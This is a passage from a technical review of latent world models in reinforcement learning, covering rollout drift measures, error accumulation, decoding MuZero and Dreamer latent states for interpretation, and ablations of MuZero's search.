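A raw distance also has no natural scale. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, divide it by the average distance between encodings of unrelated states, so a score of 1 means that the prediction is as far off as an arbitrary state would be. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, divides the model's error by the error of assuming that nothing moves. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use an $R^2$ score that they call latent rollout consistency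 (LRC). Over a set of episodes $e$, for coordinates that vary between episodes, it amounts to

$$\mathrm{LRC}(k)=1-\frac{\sum_e\lVert z_{e,k}-\hat z_{e,k}\rVert^2}{\sum_e\lVert z_{e,k}-\bar z_k\rVert^2}$$

where $z_{e,k}$ is the encoding after $k$ steps, $\hat z_{e,k}$ the prediction and $\bar z_k$ the average encoding. The scale is the same as for a probe's $R^2$, but in percent. LRC leaves out the unused coordinate in the example, because the encoder always sets it to 0. But if the encoder let it flicker between 0 and 0.01, the whole gap would count. With a total variance of 0.5 in the other coordinates, LRC would fall from 1 to about −1 without any change in the agent's predictions.

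The distance between encodings can also stop growing as the real distance increases. Singh studied a reproduction of LeWM in TwoRoom, a navigation task with two rooms joined by a door. Encodings of positions 80 to 100 units apart were 20.6 apart on average, and those of positions 150 to 300 units apart were only 19.9 apart. A rollout that ends on the wrong side of the map may therefore have no more latent error than one that ends half as far from the true position.

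### How small errors accumulate

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error that $g$ makes in one step from a correct encoding. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which $g$ can stretch the distance between two latent states that receive the same action. If the gap after $k$ steps is $e_k$, the next step can stretch it to at most $Le_k$ and add at most $\varepsilon$. The gap starts at zero, so

$$e_{k+1}\le Le_k+\varepsilon,\qquad e_k\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

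With an error of 0.01 per step, the bound gives:

| Stretching factor $L$ | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | Never above 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Grows by 0.01 per step |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 1.9 | Grows exponentially |

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) gives a version of the bound that includes an error $e_0$ in the first encoding. When $L$ is above 1, this bound grows like $(e_0+\varepsilon/(L-1))L^k$, so the contribution from the initial encoding error eventually grows at the same rate as the contribution from errors in the dynamics function.

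These are worst cases, because errors in different directions can cancel, and $g$ may stretch distances in some regions and shrink them in others. A factor above 1 isn't necessarily a fault. A pole balanced almost upright can fall left or right, so an accurate model has to move two nearly equal states apart. A model that shrinks every distance will have a flat error curve, but it also loses information about its starting state. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compares four world models on simple simulated scenes. The error of one of them, MoSim, was low at first and then grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three grew much less. *SmallWorlds* suggests that those three may gradually lose information during the rollout and rely instead on their general knowledge of the dynamics.

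Predicting further ahead is usually harder, and errors also accumulate when a model is fed its own predictions, so an ordinary error curve mixes two effects. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (2026) separates them for a model called DexWM by predicting the same moment, two seconds ahead, in different numbers of steps. Over 256 tasks, the latent error was 0.818 for one step, where the model received the sum of all the actions, 0.868 for four steps and 0.994 for eight. Feeding the model its own predictions over eight steps made the error about 22% larger than in a single step, even though the eight-step version had more detailed information about the actions.

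### Two separate paths in a small MuZero agent

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plots both the imagined and the encoded latent states of a MuZero agent small enough to inspect. The agent was trained on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb the hill on the right. The true state is two numbers, position and velocity. The latent state has four, which MuZero rescales so that the smallest is always 0 and the largest always 1.

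They encoded all positions and velocities and projected the encodings onto the three directions of greatest variance. In a blog post on the project, de Vries and Voskuil report that these directions captured about 90% of the variance. Early in training, the encodings lay close together. By the end they had spread out, and the grid of positions and velocities was still recognisable, though curved and stretched. The agent had recovered much of the true state from rewards and its own search results.

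The distortion reflected differences in value. A car with barely enough momentum reaches the top, while a slightly slower one has to roll back and try again. These two situations are neighbours on the grid but have very different values, and the encoder placed them far apart. This fits the theory, since MuZero's loss favours encoders that separate situations with different values.

De Vries and colleagues then compared the encodings from a successful run with a rollout of the same actions from the same starting point. In different experiments, they repeatedly saw the rollout diverge from the encodings into a different region of the latent space. According to the blog post, the values along the two paths stayed similar, though the plots don't show this. If so, $f$ has learned to evaluate both kinds of latent state, and the separation is a less extreme form of the unused coordinate. However,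 what $f$ learns about a situation from its encoding may not apply to the unrolled latent state for the same situation.

To bring the paths together, they tried two penalties. The first, which they call contrastive, is the squared distance between each unrolled latent state and the matching encoding. They blocked its gradient through the later encodings, so that it pulled the unrolled states towards the encodings and not the other way round. The second trains a decoder to reproduce the real observation from each unrolled latent state. Both brought the paths closer, especially the contrastive penalty.

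The penalties had mixed effects on play. MuZero solved CartPole in roughly 75% of runs. Neither penalty consistently improved on this, and the success rate fell with an intermediate penalty weight. On MountainCar, both penalties sped up learning on average over ten runs, but all versions reached the same final performance. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the penalties help most when rewards are rare, because observations then give the model something to learn from before the first success.

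Another test "blindfolded" the agent by giving it real observations only at fixed intervals, so that it had to rely on its own rollout in between. All versions still solved MountainCar with one observation every 10 steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. With fewer observations, most of them got worse. Only the four-dimensional agent with the contrastive penalty still succeeded with 200 steps between observations, which meant acting for a whole episode on the first observation alone. These results come from one run per version. MountainCar is also a forgiving test, because the car always starts in the same small region and a well-timed series of pushes will usually work.

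### Decoded rollouts in five games

Guei, Ju and colleagues made a broader set of measurements in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, first released in 2024. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, 15×15 Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each agent had a decoder that learned to reproduce the observations from encodings and from latent states unrolled for up to five steps. The decoder loss had a weight of 1 in the board games and 25 in the Atari games, where the images are harder to learn. In the Atari games only, they also added a loss that pulls unrolled latent states towards encodings.

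To find out whether the decoder changed the agents' strength, they trained a second agent for each game without it:

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

A lead of 89 Elo points means winning about five games in eight. It may not mean much here, because Go agents with other weights for the two losses ranged from 919 to 1,131 points without a clear trend. The decoder doesn't seem to harm the agents much, but similar playing strength doesn't show that their latent states drift as much as an ordinary MuZero's. In the Atari games, even the agents without a decoder were trained with the loss that counteracts drift.

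For selected positions, Guei and colleagues compared the real observation with two reconstructions. One was decoded from the encoding of that observation, and the other from a rollout that began 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps earlier. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded rollouts were accurate over a few steps but blurry by 20. In the Atari games, errors appeared sooner, especially in small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts, and the score display also blurred.

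The decoded encodings serve as a control. In Breakout, the ball was already missing from them, so its absence from the rollouts isn't evidence of drift. The latent state probably does represent the ball, since an agent that averages 359 points must have some information about where the ball is. A ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly affects the decoder's loss. *DreamFormer* (2026), which uses a transformer to predict what a robot's cameras will see, applies the same control. Images from the gripper camera were blurred even in frames that the model had just encoded, and the paper attributes this blur to the encoder and decoder rather than the rollout.

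Guei and colleagues also plotted average errors in decoded observations, latent states, policies, values and rewards over 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the beginning. They measured the errors at each step in two ways, unrolling the model either from the first observation of the game or from the observation five steps earlier. Errors were generally larger in the games from early training, which contain positions that the finished agent no longer reaches. In Go and Gomoku, errors rose and fell with every move because the model predicted the second player's moves less well. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, they levelled off after about 100 steps.

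An error curve may level off because the error has reached the size expected for two unrelated moments of the game, as with Shah and Shrestha's scale, rather than because the model has recovered. The Pong curves are hard to interpret for another reason. The errors in reward and value spiked regularly because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong time. If it predicts a point one step late, the squared error is 1 at the right step and 1 at the next, although the delay changes the discounted return by only 0.3%.

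Projections of the decoded observations showed the sharpest contrast between the two kinds of game. In the board games, rollouts from the first move stayed close to the real game until the end. In the Atari games, only the five-step rollouts stayed close. Guei and colleagues connect this difference to the five-step unroll in training and to the visual complexity of Atari screens. Another likely reason is that the list of moves in Go and Gomoku records where every stone was placed, so the dynamics function can reconstruct most of the board by tracking the moves, whereas the joystick movements in Ms. Pac-Man don't record where the ghosts went.

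All these rollouts follow moves that the agent played, but a tree search also has to evaluate moves that the agent never plays. He et al. tested how well a MuZero model predicts the value of policies from other stages of its training. The predictions were generally inaccurate for these policies, both over the 5 or 10 steps of the training unroll and over 50 steps.

### Drift in newer agents

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured LRC over up to 30 steps in 2026. On CartPole, they found:

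| Agent | True states, 10 steps | True states, 30 steps | Images, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 81.9% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

The ranking by LRC is almost the reverse of the ranking by reward. Among the agents trained on true states, LeWM had nearly perfect rollouts and earned a reward of 757, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned 871 and 878. A TD-MPC2 agent that received one image and the true velocities still earned 865, with an LRC of 5% after 30 steps. DreamerV3 doesn't use its rollouts when it acts, and TD-MPC2 plans only a short way ahead, so both can do well even if their models' predictions soon become wrong. LeWM has no policy or value network to supplement its rollouts. Its image version did badly despite its high LRC, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging up the pole takes longer than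 the 30 steps they measured. Coordinates that don't matter could explain some of TD-MPC2's low LRC, but not all of it, because the decoded pole and cart were also wrong.

In other Dreamer-type agents, errors also grow quickly, though seldom exponentially. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) replays real driving actions through the model. The average error in predicted reward rose from 0.855 after one step to 3.698 after five, about what the accumulation formula gives for $L=0.93$. The errors were also biased, since the model predicted collisions and other disasters too often. In *Tape* (2026), a benchmark of grids that change according to simple rules, the error of a Dreamer-style model grew about fourfold by 16 steps, which would correspond to $L=0.75$. These values of $L$ summarise the error curves and don't measure how much $g$ stretches distances.

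*HaM-World* (2026) shows that a model whose error grows faster can still be more accurate over the steps a planner uses. On a simulated finger task, TD-MPC2's squared error rose only from 3.48 at 3 steps to 3.90 at 20, while that of the paper's own model rose from 0.72 to 11.55. The paper's model was still more accurate for the first seven steps, which was the planners' full horizon.

*Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) compares DreamerV3's rollouts with real physics instead of with encodings. The imagined motion departed from constant velocity about 180 times as much as the real motion over 16 steps, and about 30 times as much over 64 steps. Over 64 steps, friction changed the real motion but had little effect on the imagined motion. Measures based on the nearest encoding could miss such errors, and could also miss errors in the rollouts that Berger and colleagues saw bending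 back towards familiar states.

Singh's results for LeWM are more favourable. After 5 environment steps in TwoRoom, the error in the imagined latent state was 6.6% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. This ratio rose to 9.0% after 25 steps and 18.9% after 75. The planner imagined only 25 steps ahead, so drift was not why it failed to reach distant goals.

Drift did matter when Singh replaced the planner's cost function, the latent distance to the goal, with a small network trained on encoded frames to estimate how many steps apart two frames were. Replacing one of the two encodings with an imagined latent state raised the network's error by 3% with Singh's own LeWM weights, and by 74% with the weights released by LeWM's developers, which gave less accurate one-step predictions. Training the network on imagined latent states as well reduced the 74% increase to 11%. Even so, the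 agent with the released weights reached only 34% of distant goals, against 70% with a simpler cost function that decodes positions linearly. Singh attributes this gap to linear functions degrading more gently when their inputs drift. The study covers only one environment and one training run per set of weights, but it measures how drift affects the network that scores the plans, which is the effect that matters most for planning.

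### What the training unroll changes

In a rollout, the dynamics function takes its own imperfect outputs as inputs, which never happens in single-step training. MuZero is trained on five-step unrolls, which do include this. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the loss by the number of steps to keep the total gradient about the same size, so a longer unroll would give each step a smaller share of it.

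Better one-step predictions don't necessarily lead to better plans. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) followed joint-embedding models through training on PushT, using a frozen decoder to express errors in physical units. One-step error kept falling in all three training runs, but planning stopped improving after the first pass through the data. Over the 15 later checkpoints, the correlation between one-step error and planning performance was −0.01.

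*How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?* (2026) compares one-step training with four-step training in a version of PushT with chance events. After 16 steps, the model's nearest candidate was 43.7 pixels from the real outcome with one-step training and 29.3 pixels with four-step training. The four-step model also beat a one-step model trained for 1.5 times as long. In a simpler environment with bouncing shapes, the benefit disappeared when the model took the same number of training steps but received the true frame each time instead of its own prediction, so the benefit came from training on its own predictions.

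The same pattern appears in long robot tasks. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) shows decoded rollouts from a LeWM-style model. In several cases they deviated clearly from step 50 onward, and in all three of the longest tasks they were badly corrupted by step 100. A model trained on its own predictions did better. These results are one example per task, not averages.

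Training on more steps helps only up to a point, however. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) trained dynamics models on top of five frozen image and video encoders. They measured how far ahead a target could lie before the model stopped ranking an expert's actions above at least 90% of random alternatives. With the encoder V-JEPA 2.1 and five-step rollouts, this range was 5 steps after one-step training and 10 after five-step training. Training on up to 20 steps didn't extend it, and with another encoder, VideoMAEv2, training on more steps didn't help at all.

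Drift doesn't explain that limit. When Alrasheed and colleagues extended the imagined rollouts all the way to the target, the model trained on five steps still ranked the expert's actions reliably 30 steps ahead. When they kept the five-step rollouts but replaced the model with the real simulator, which has no drift, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from 5 to 20 steps away. If a rollout ends well short of the target, it is hard to score the plan by its distance from the target, even when the rollout is accurate.

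Very long training unrolls don't remove drift either. Shah and Shrestha trained a model of a chaotic physical system with no actions to match encoded observations over 128 steps. After 39 steps, the gap between its rollouts and the encodings was still 0.39 of the distance between unrelated states, and it later approached 1. When they also trained the decoder on the rollouts, the gap fell only to 0.33, but the decoded forecast stayed within their error limit for 70 steps instead of 39. Part of the improvement came from the decoder learning to decode drifted latent states, much as MuZero's $f$ does over its five-step training unrolls. Chaos alone can't account for most of the drift, because at the system's average rate of divergence, a small error grows by only about 18% in 39 steps.

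## Decoding search trees and imagined futures

A decoder could, in principle, let researchers read an agent's plan before the agent acts. They would select latent states from a search tree or an imagined rollout, decode them into boards or images, and check that the agent's choice depended on what the decoded states show.

Even choosing which latent states to decode is difficult, because a tree search bases its move on many lines of play. MuZero rates a move by averaging the returns of every simulation that began with it. If 300 simulations began with a move and values lie between −1 and 1, changing one leaf from a certain loss to a certain win raises the move's average by only 2/300, or about 0.007. Decoding a single position therefore shows something the search evaluated but rarely explains the move.

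### A decoded Gomoku tree

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei and colleagues decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree and compared each decoded board with the true one. The decoded boards were clear for legal positions but blurred for one node that followed an illegal move and four nodes beyond the end of the game.

Near the end of a game, nodes beyond the final position can make up most of the tree, since MuZero applies the real rules only at the root. Suppose 300 of 400 simulations begin with a winning move. The first of these adds a node for the finished position, and each of the other 299 adds a node beyond it, so about 75% of the new nodes represent positions that can't occur. If 3,800 of 4,000 simulations begin with that move, the share rises to about 95%.

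Guei and colleagues take the blur as a sign that the model is unfamiliar with these situations. But the value estimates stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end of the game. Training on finished games teaches MuZero's prediction function $f$ to keep repeating the result, at least over the five steps of a training unroll. The decoder has no comparable examples to learn from, because no real game contains a board that follows a win or an illegal move. The blur at these nodes therefore doesn't mean that the search has gone wrong.

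### When value errors cancel

Errors in individual values do little harm if averaging removes them. To test whether it does, Guei and colleagues averaged $N$ successive value predictions along an unrolled sequence, a simplified version of how the search averages over a subtree. In Go and Gomoku, a larger $N$ reduced the errors. In Pong, the errors were small, and changing $N$ made no significant difference.

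They explain the benefit with the theory of UCT, an older rule for choosing which branch a tree search explores next. Suppose that action $i$ has the true value $\mu_i$ and that simulation $t$ through it returns this value plus an error $\delta_{i,t}$. After $n_i$ simulations, the average is

$$\overline X_i=\mu_i+\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

The probability that UCT chooses a wrong action approaches zero as the number of simulations grows. Guei and colleagues argue that this remains true with an inaccurate model if the average error also approaches zero. Individual errors may grow with depth, as they do in practice, provided they keep cancelling each other out.

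If two moves are worth 0.6 and 0.5, and the simulation errors are independent with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 100 simulations of each move has a typical error of 0.05. After 2,500 simulations of each, the typical error is 0.01, which is small enough to distinguish the moves. If the errors for the worse move average +0.2 instead, its estimate approaches 0.7, and the search will favor it no matter how long it runs.

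Errors in a tree are probably not independent, because all the nodes below a move descend from one unrolled latent state. If that state no longer represents the ball, the values below it share the error, and averaging more of them won't remove it. Guei and colleagues extend their assumption to trees by dividing a tree into non-overlapping sequences, but sequences with a common ancestor can still share errors. Their Pong result also fits shared errors, since they infer that the values there are consistently too high or too low. Averaging can't reduce a constant error, but if the error is the same for every action, it doesn't affect which action is chosen, which may be why it did no visible damage.

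Guei and colleagues ran a more practical test by varying the number of simulations per move. The agents had trained with only 16 in the board games and 18 in the Atari games. Each agent's performance was measured relative to its own performance at 400 simulations. In Go and Gomoku, more simulations led to stronger play. In Pong, performance stayed the same because the agent was already close to a perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

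Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors caused the fall. If so, the errors don't cancel in those two games, and the theoretical argument doesn't apply to those games. Running the same searches with the real game in place of the dynamics function would show how much of the fall comes from the learned model.

### Decoded imagination in Dreamer

Dreamer's ordinary training includes the decoder, so the decoded images describe the normal agent rather than a modified one. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the first paper on DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) gave the model five images and a full sequence of actions, then decoded its predictions for the next 45 frames. They presented examples from a maze and a four-legged robot as evidence that the model had learned the structure of each environment.

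These pictures test the dynamics but don't show a plan, because the actions came from a recording. If the actor chose the imagined actions instead, the rollout would forecast the agent's behaviour, but it still wouldn't be a plan that the agent follows. Dreamer acts without lookahead, so it would take the same action whether or not anyone computed the rollout.

The rollouts that shaped Dreamer's behaviour took place during training, and there are too many to inspect. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) reports that DreamerV2 learned each game from 468 billion imagined latent states. It generated no images while learning its behaviour, so a person who watches a decoded rollout sees images that the actor never received.

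The same paper shows how strongly the decoder affects what Dreamer's latent states contain. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from training the latent states, performance fell on 51 of 55 Atari games, and the median score dropped from 1.64 times a human gamer's to 0.04. Stopping the reward loss in the same way made little difference. DreamerV2 did unusually badly at Video Pinball, where the ball is a single pixel, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss did too little to train the model to represent it.

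A ball missing from the decoded image can therefore mean different things in the two agents. Guei and colleagues' Breakout agent played too well to have lost track of the ball, although its decoded screens didn't show it. In DreamerV2, the image loss was the main influence on the latent states, so a ball that the decoder never learns to draw may be missing from them too. *MuDreamer* (2024) presents a version of Dreamer that doesn't need reconstruction, so viewing its latent states as images would require a separate decoder.

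### Showing people what the agent expected

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used decoded latent states to explain an agent's failures to people who aren't AI experts. They added a second model to DreamerV3 and trained it on the same stored experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the situation that came before a given action and its result. When the agent does something unexpected, the user names the action it should have taken. The reverse model produces an image of a situation in which the agent would have taken that action.

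Singh and colleagues tested this on 70 people with a simulated agent that makes coffee from fictional recipes. They trained the agent in a kitchen that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent failed. Every participant saw a video and four snapshots of the failure. The 37 people in the treatment group also saw what the agent had expected at each snapshot. Participants had to choose the right object and the right description of what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right by guessing.

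| Change to the kitchen | Correct with expected images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

People who saw the images also reported more trust and less mental effort, and took about the same time. The effect on accuracy is large, but it doesn't show that people learned from the images why the agent acted. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agent to one kitchen, so an image of what it expected would look much like the unaltered kitchen. Anyone who sees the altered and unaltered kitchens side by side can spot the difference. Testing a third group with ordinary screenshots of the unaltered kitchen would show whether the agent's model contributed anything more. Feeding each generated situation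 back to the actor, to check that it chooses the action in question, would also help.

Other recent work uses imagined futures to predict or prevent failures. *DreamTest* (2026) adapts Dreamer's model to test an already trained agent. It starts from a proposed configuration of the environment, generates an episode in latent space, and predicts whether the agent would fail. The imagined episode depends on a learned model of the agent's actions. This episode can help testers find configurations in which the agent fails, but it isn't a record of the agent's own expectations.

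In *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a robot chooses its action by comparing imagined futures. Its policy proposes several actions, a world model predicts the outcome of each, and a value model ranks the outcomes. Decoding those futures would come close to reading a plan. But the value model sometimes ranked a worse action higher because the outcomes looked alike from the robot's only camera, and a person looking at decoded images from that camera would have the same trouble telling them apart. Imagining and ranking futures 10 steps long also takes about a second, compared with 0.08 seconds for the policy alone.

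### Explaining a search tree in words

A tree with hundreds of nodes is too large to read node by node, even if every decoded picture is perfect, so researchers have tried to summarise search trees with language models. An, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, translate a user's question into statements of formal logic and check them against the tree, so that the answer is consistent with what the search recorded. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, object that experts have to redesign such logical templates whenever the task changes.

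Their alternative gives the language model the recorded tree directly. The language model identifies which state and action a question is about, and a separate rule-based step, with a person involved, decides whether the tree contains enough evidence to answer it. If not, the search runs more simulations from the relevant node. This matters for questions about actions the agent rejected, which the search may have hardly explored.

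Lu and colleagues tried the system on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent slips on ice and must avoid holes. The language model identified the right state in 20 cases but the right action in only 15. Fifteen of the final explanations passed all their checks for key evidence. Lu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the explanations help users.

The printed example shows why checking for key evidence isn't enough. According to the explanation, the agent went left because that action had the highest average value, −0.733, which fits the recorded total of −265.91 over 363 visits. But the explanation lists the risk of going down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. It also compares only three actions, without accounting for the fourth.

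In FrozenLake, the search tree's nodes are grid squares that the language model can refer to by number. MuZero's nodes are latent states, so a summary of its tree would have to rely on decoded boards or screens and would repeat any errors in them. Even a perfect summary would only describe what the search calculated, including any wrong prediction that a move wins.

### Separating the decoder from the latent state

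A decoder that trains with the agent can change the latent states it is supposed to reveal. Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the decoder loss in Breakout. With the loss that pulls unrolled latent states towards encodings also switched on, they found:

| Weight of decoder loss | Decoded screens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly incorrect | 384 |
| 15 | Mostly incorrect | 382 |
| 25 | Much better | 359 |
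| 35 | Much better | 359 |

Agents whose latent states decoded into bad pictures played at least as well as those with good ones. In Go, misplaced stones appeared only at decoder weights below 1, around a ko, where the rules forbid an immediate recapture. Yet the strongest Go agent had a weight of 0.1. These results don't show whether a higher weight put more detail into the latent states or only trained the decoder better. One could test this by freezing each agent and training a new decoder on its latent states until it stops improving. If the new pictures are equally good for every agent, the latent states already contained the detail at low weights.

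A decoder trained after the agent can't alter the latent states, but it can learn what scenes usually look like and add details that the latent states don't contain. Suppose a door is closed in 95% of the training images and the latent state contains no information about the door. The decoder can draw a closed door every time and be right 95% of the time. Testing it only on scenes with an open door would expose the problem.

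A blurry decoded image can be more informative than a sharp one. If the latent state leaves a ball equally likely to be in any of 10 places, a decoder trained on squared error will draw a faint ball in all 10. A decoder that samples realistic images will draw a sharp ball in only one, which wrongly suggests that the latent state specifies the ball's position. Decoding the same latent state several times would reveal the uncertainty, because the ball would move from sample to sample.

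*See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) trains decoders on the latent states of an already trained navigation robot. Given a latent state predicted for 0.4 seconds ahead, these decoders recover free space, depth and object layout more accurately than decoders given standard image features of the real future frame. However, most of a scene doesn't change in 0.4 seconds. Decoding the robot's current latent state and scoring the result against the future scene would show how much of the accuracy comes from prediction. The paper has separate evidence that prediction matters to behaviour, since the robot collided in 13.5% of episodes with the trained prediction and in 18.1% without it.

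The remaining possibility is that a picture is accurate but the policy ignores what it shows. Researchers can test this by changing the latent state and seeing what follows. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for the predictions of DreamerV3 and two other world models. They let each model predict four steps ahead, then at the next step replaced part of its internal state with values computed from the real observation. The model then predicted eight more steps without further changes, and they scored its images against the real ones.

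The replacement improved the later images in all nine combinations of model and task, so the images don't come from the decoder alone but also depend on the internal state. In DreamerV3 the gain was only about one percentage point over the eight steps. Most of the later effect disappeared when Yao and colleagues reset the deterministic memory, but it remained when they reset the sampled part of the latent state. Editing only the sampled part at one step may therefore miss most of what Dreamer carries forward.

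Decoded images can also improve without the latent state becoming more accurate. On CartPole, an edit trained to improve DreamerV3's images raised the later scores by 3.2 points, while replacing latent values with those from the real observation raised them by only 0.9. The replacement left the drifted memory in place, which may be why the trained edit did better.

Yao and colleagues measured images, but the same method would work for decisions. In Breakout, one could shift the ball by a few pixels in the real screen and encode both versions. If the policy changes but the decoded screens look the same, the agent uses information missing from the decoded screens. If the ball moves in the decoded screen but the policy and value stay the same, even where the shift should matter, the agent isn't using the ball position shown there. For a search tree, one could replace the latent state at a single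 node, rerun the search below it, and check whether the agent chooses the same move.

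## How much MuZero relies on search over its learned model

Researchers have tested how much the whole agent depends on its search by switching the search off in different parts of training and play. Replacing one latent state and rerunning the search tests only a single decision.

MuZero uses its tree search in three ways. During data collection, the search picks the moves, which determines the situations the agent learns from. During training, it supplies targets for the policy and value networks. After training, it picks the agent's moves during evaluation. A bad move at test time can lose the game, while later experience may correct a bad training target. An agent could also search only during training and then play from its policy network without using the model.

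### Switching off search in training and in play

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these uses on eight tasks. Three were maze or action games: Ms. Pacman and Hero on Atari, and Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman. The others were the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three simulated control tasks in which the agent swings up a double pendulum (Acrobot), makes a cheetah run or keeps a humanoid standing. They trained five versions of the agent:

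| Version | Training targets | Moves during data collection | Moves at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step of lookahead | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | One step of lookahead | Full search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy network | 90.3% |
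| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

On this scale, an untrained agent scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%. With one step of lookahead, the agent evaluates each action by its predicted reward and the value of the next latent state.

Search during training accounts for much more of the score than search at test time. Its exact share is harder to determine, because Hamrick and colleagues trained One-Step's model to predict only one step ahead and the other versions' models to predict five. Part of the 20-point gain from One-Step to Learn or Data may therefore come from training the model on longer sequences. Comparing Data with Learn+Data avoids this problem, since the two differ only in their training targets. Targets from a full search raised the median by about 24 points.

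The medians hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Data | Learn | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 28% | 0% | 33% |
| 9×9 Go | 35% | 49% | 56% |
| Humanoid | 86% | 77% | 88% |
| Sokoban | 0% | 69% | 88% |
| Ms. Pacman | 58% | 46% | 93% |
| Cheetah | 76% | 89% | 95% |
| Minipacman | 105% | 68% | 97% |
| Hero | 109% | 92% | 100% |

In Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, the agent learned nothing useful without search-based targets. In Hero and Minipacman, however, the agent with one-step targets beat full MuZero. Search at test time made a big difference in only two tasks, Go and Acrobot. In Go, full MuZero won 72% of its games against a program of strong amateur level, while the policy network alone won 40%. In Acrobot, full MuZero earned a reward of 620, and the policy network alone earned 203.

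Hamrick and colleagues also tested trained MuZero agents with search turned off, on every task except Go. Performance was 7.4 percentage points higher with search. On five tasks, they repeated the main comparison with an extra loss for reconstructing observations, and the overall pattern stayed the same. On Acrobot, however, the Learn version earned rewards for the first time. They conclude that its model without the extra loss had been too poor for search to identify which early actions led to later rewards.

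### Shallow trees, large budgets and a perfect simulator

Hamrick and colleagues limited MuZero's search tree during training to a depth of between one and five steps, then tested the policy network alone. The limit made little difference in most tasks, which suggests that MuZero did not need accurate forecasts of the distant future in those tasks. Two-step trees gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees still helped in Go, where the rank correlation between depth and performance was 0.96, but they hurt performance in Minipacman, where the correlation was −0.88.

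The number of simulations per move during training mattered more. Performance rose with the number of simulations in every task, though in many tasks it fell again beyond a certain point. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were enough for MuZero to learn well.

Trained agents gained little from searching more than they had in training. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual budget (50 in most tasks). Scores rose slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban and fell in Minipacman. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the model may have accumulated. Guei and colleagues later found a similar decline in Breakout and Ms. Pacman with thousands of simulations.

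They then replaced the learned dynamics with the real simulator, which removes those errors. The median gain over the usual agent was only about 2 points, even with 625 simulations. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator also has information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. A perfect model would therefore improve most of these agents only slightly on familiar tasks.

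A perfect model helped more in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance fell sharply with more. Search with the simulator, which is a perfect model, gave larger gains, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but performance levelled off far below that of an agent trained on the new mazes. The search still relied on policy and value networks that had not learned these mazes well.

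Switching the planner to breadth-first search hurt performance much more than any change of model. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before it goes deeper, and this version ignored the policy prior and picked the action with the highest value found. Performance collapsed however much the agent searched, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once, and the agent then chose much worse actions than the policy network alone did. The simulator's transitions were exact, so the errors must have come from the learned values.

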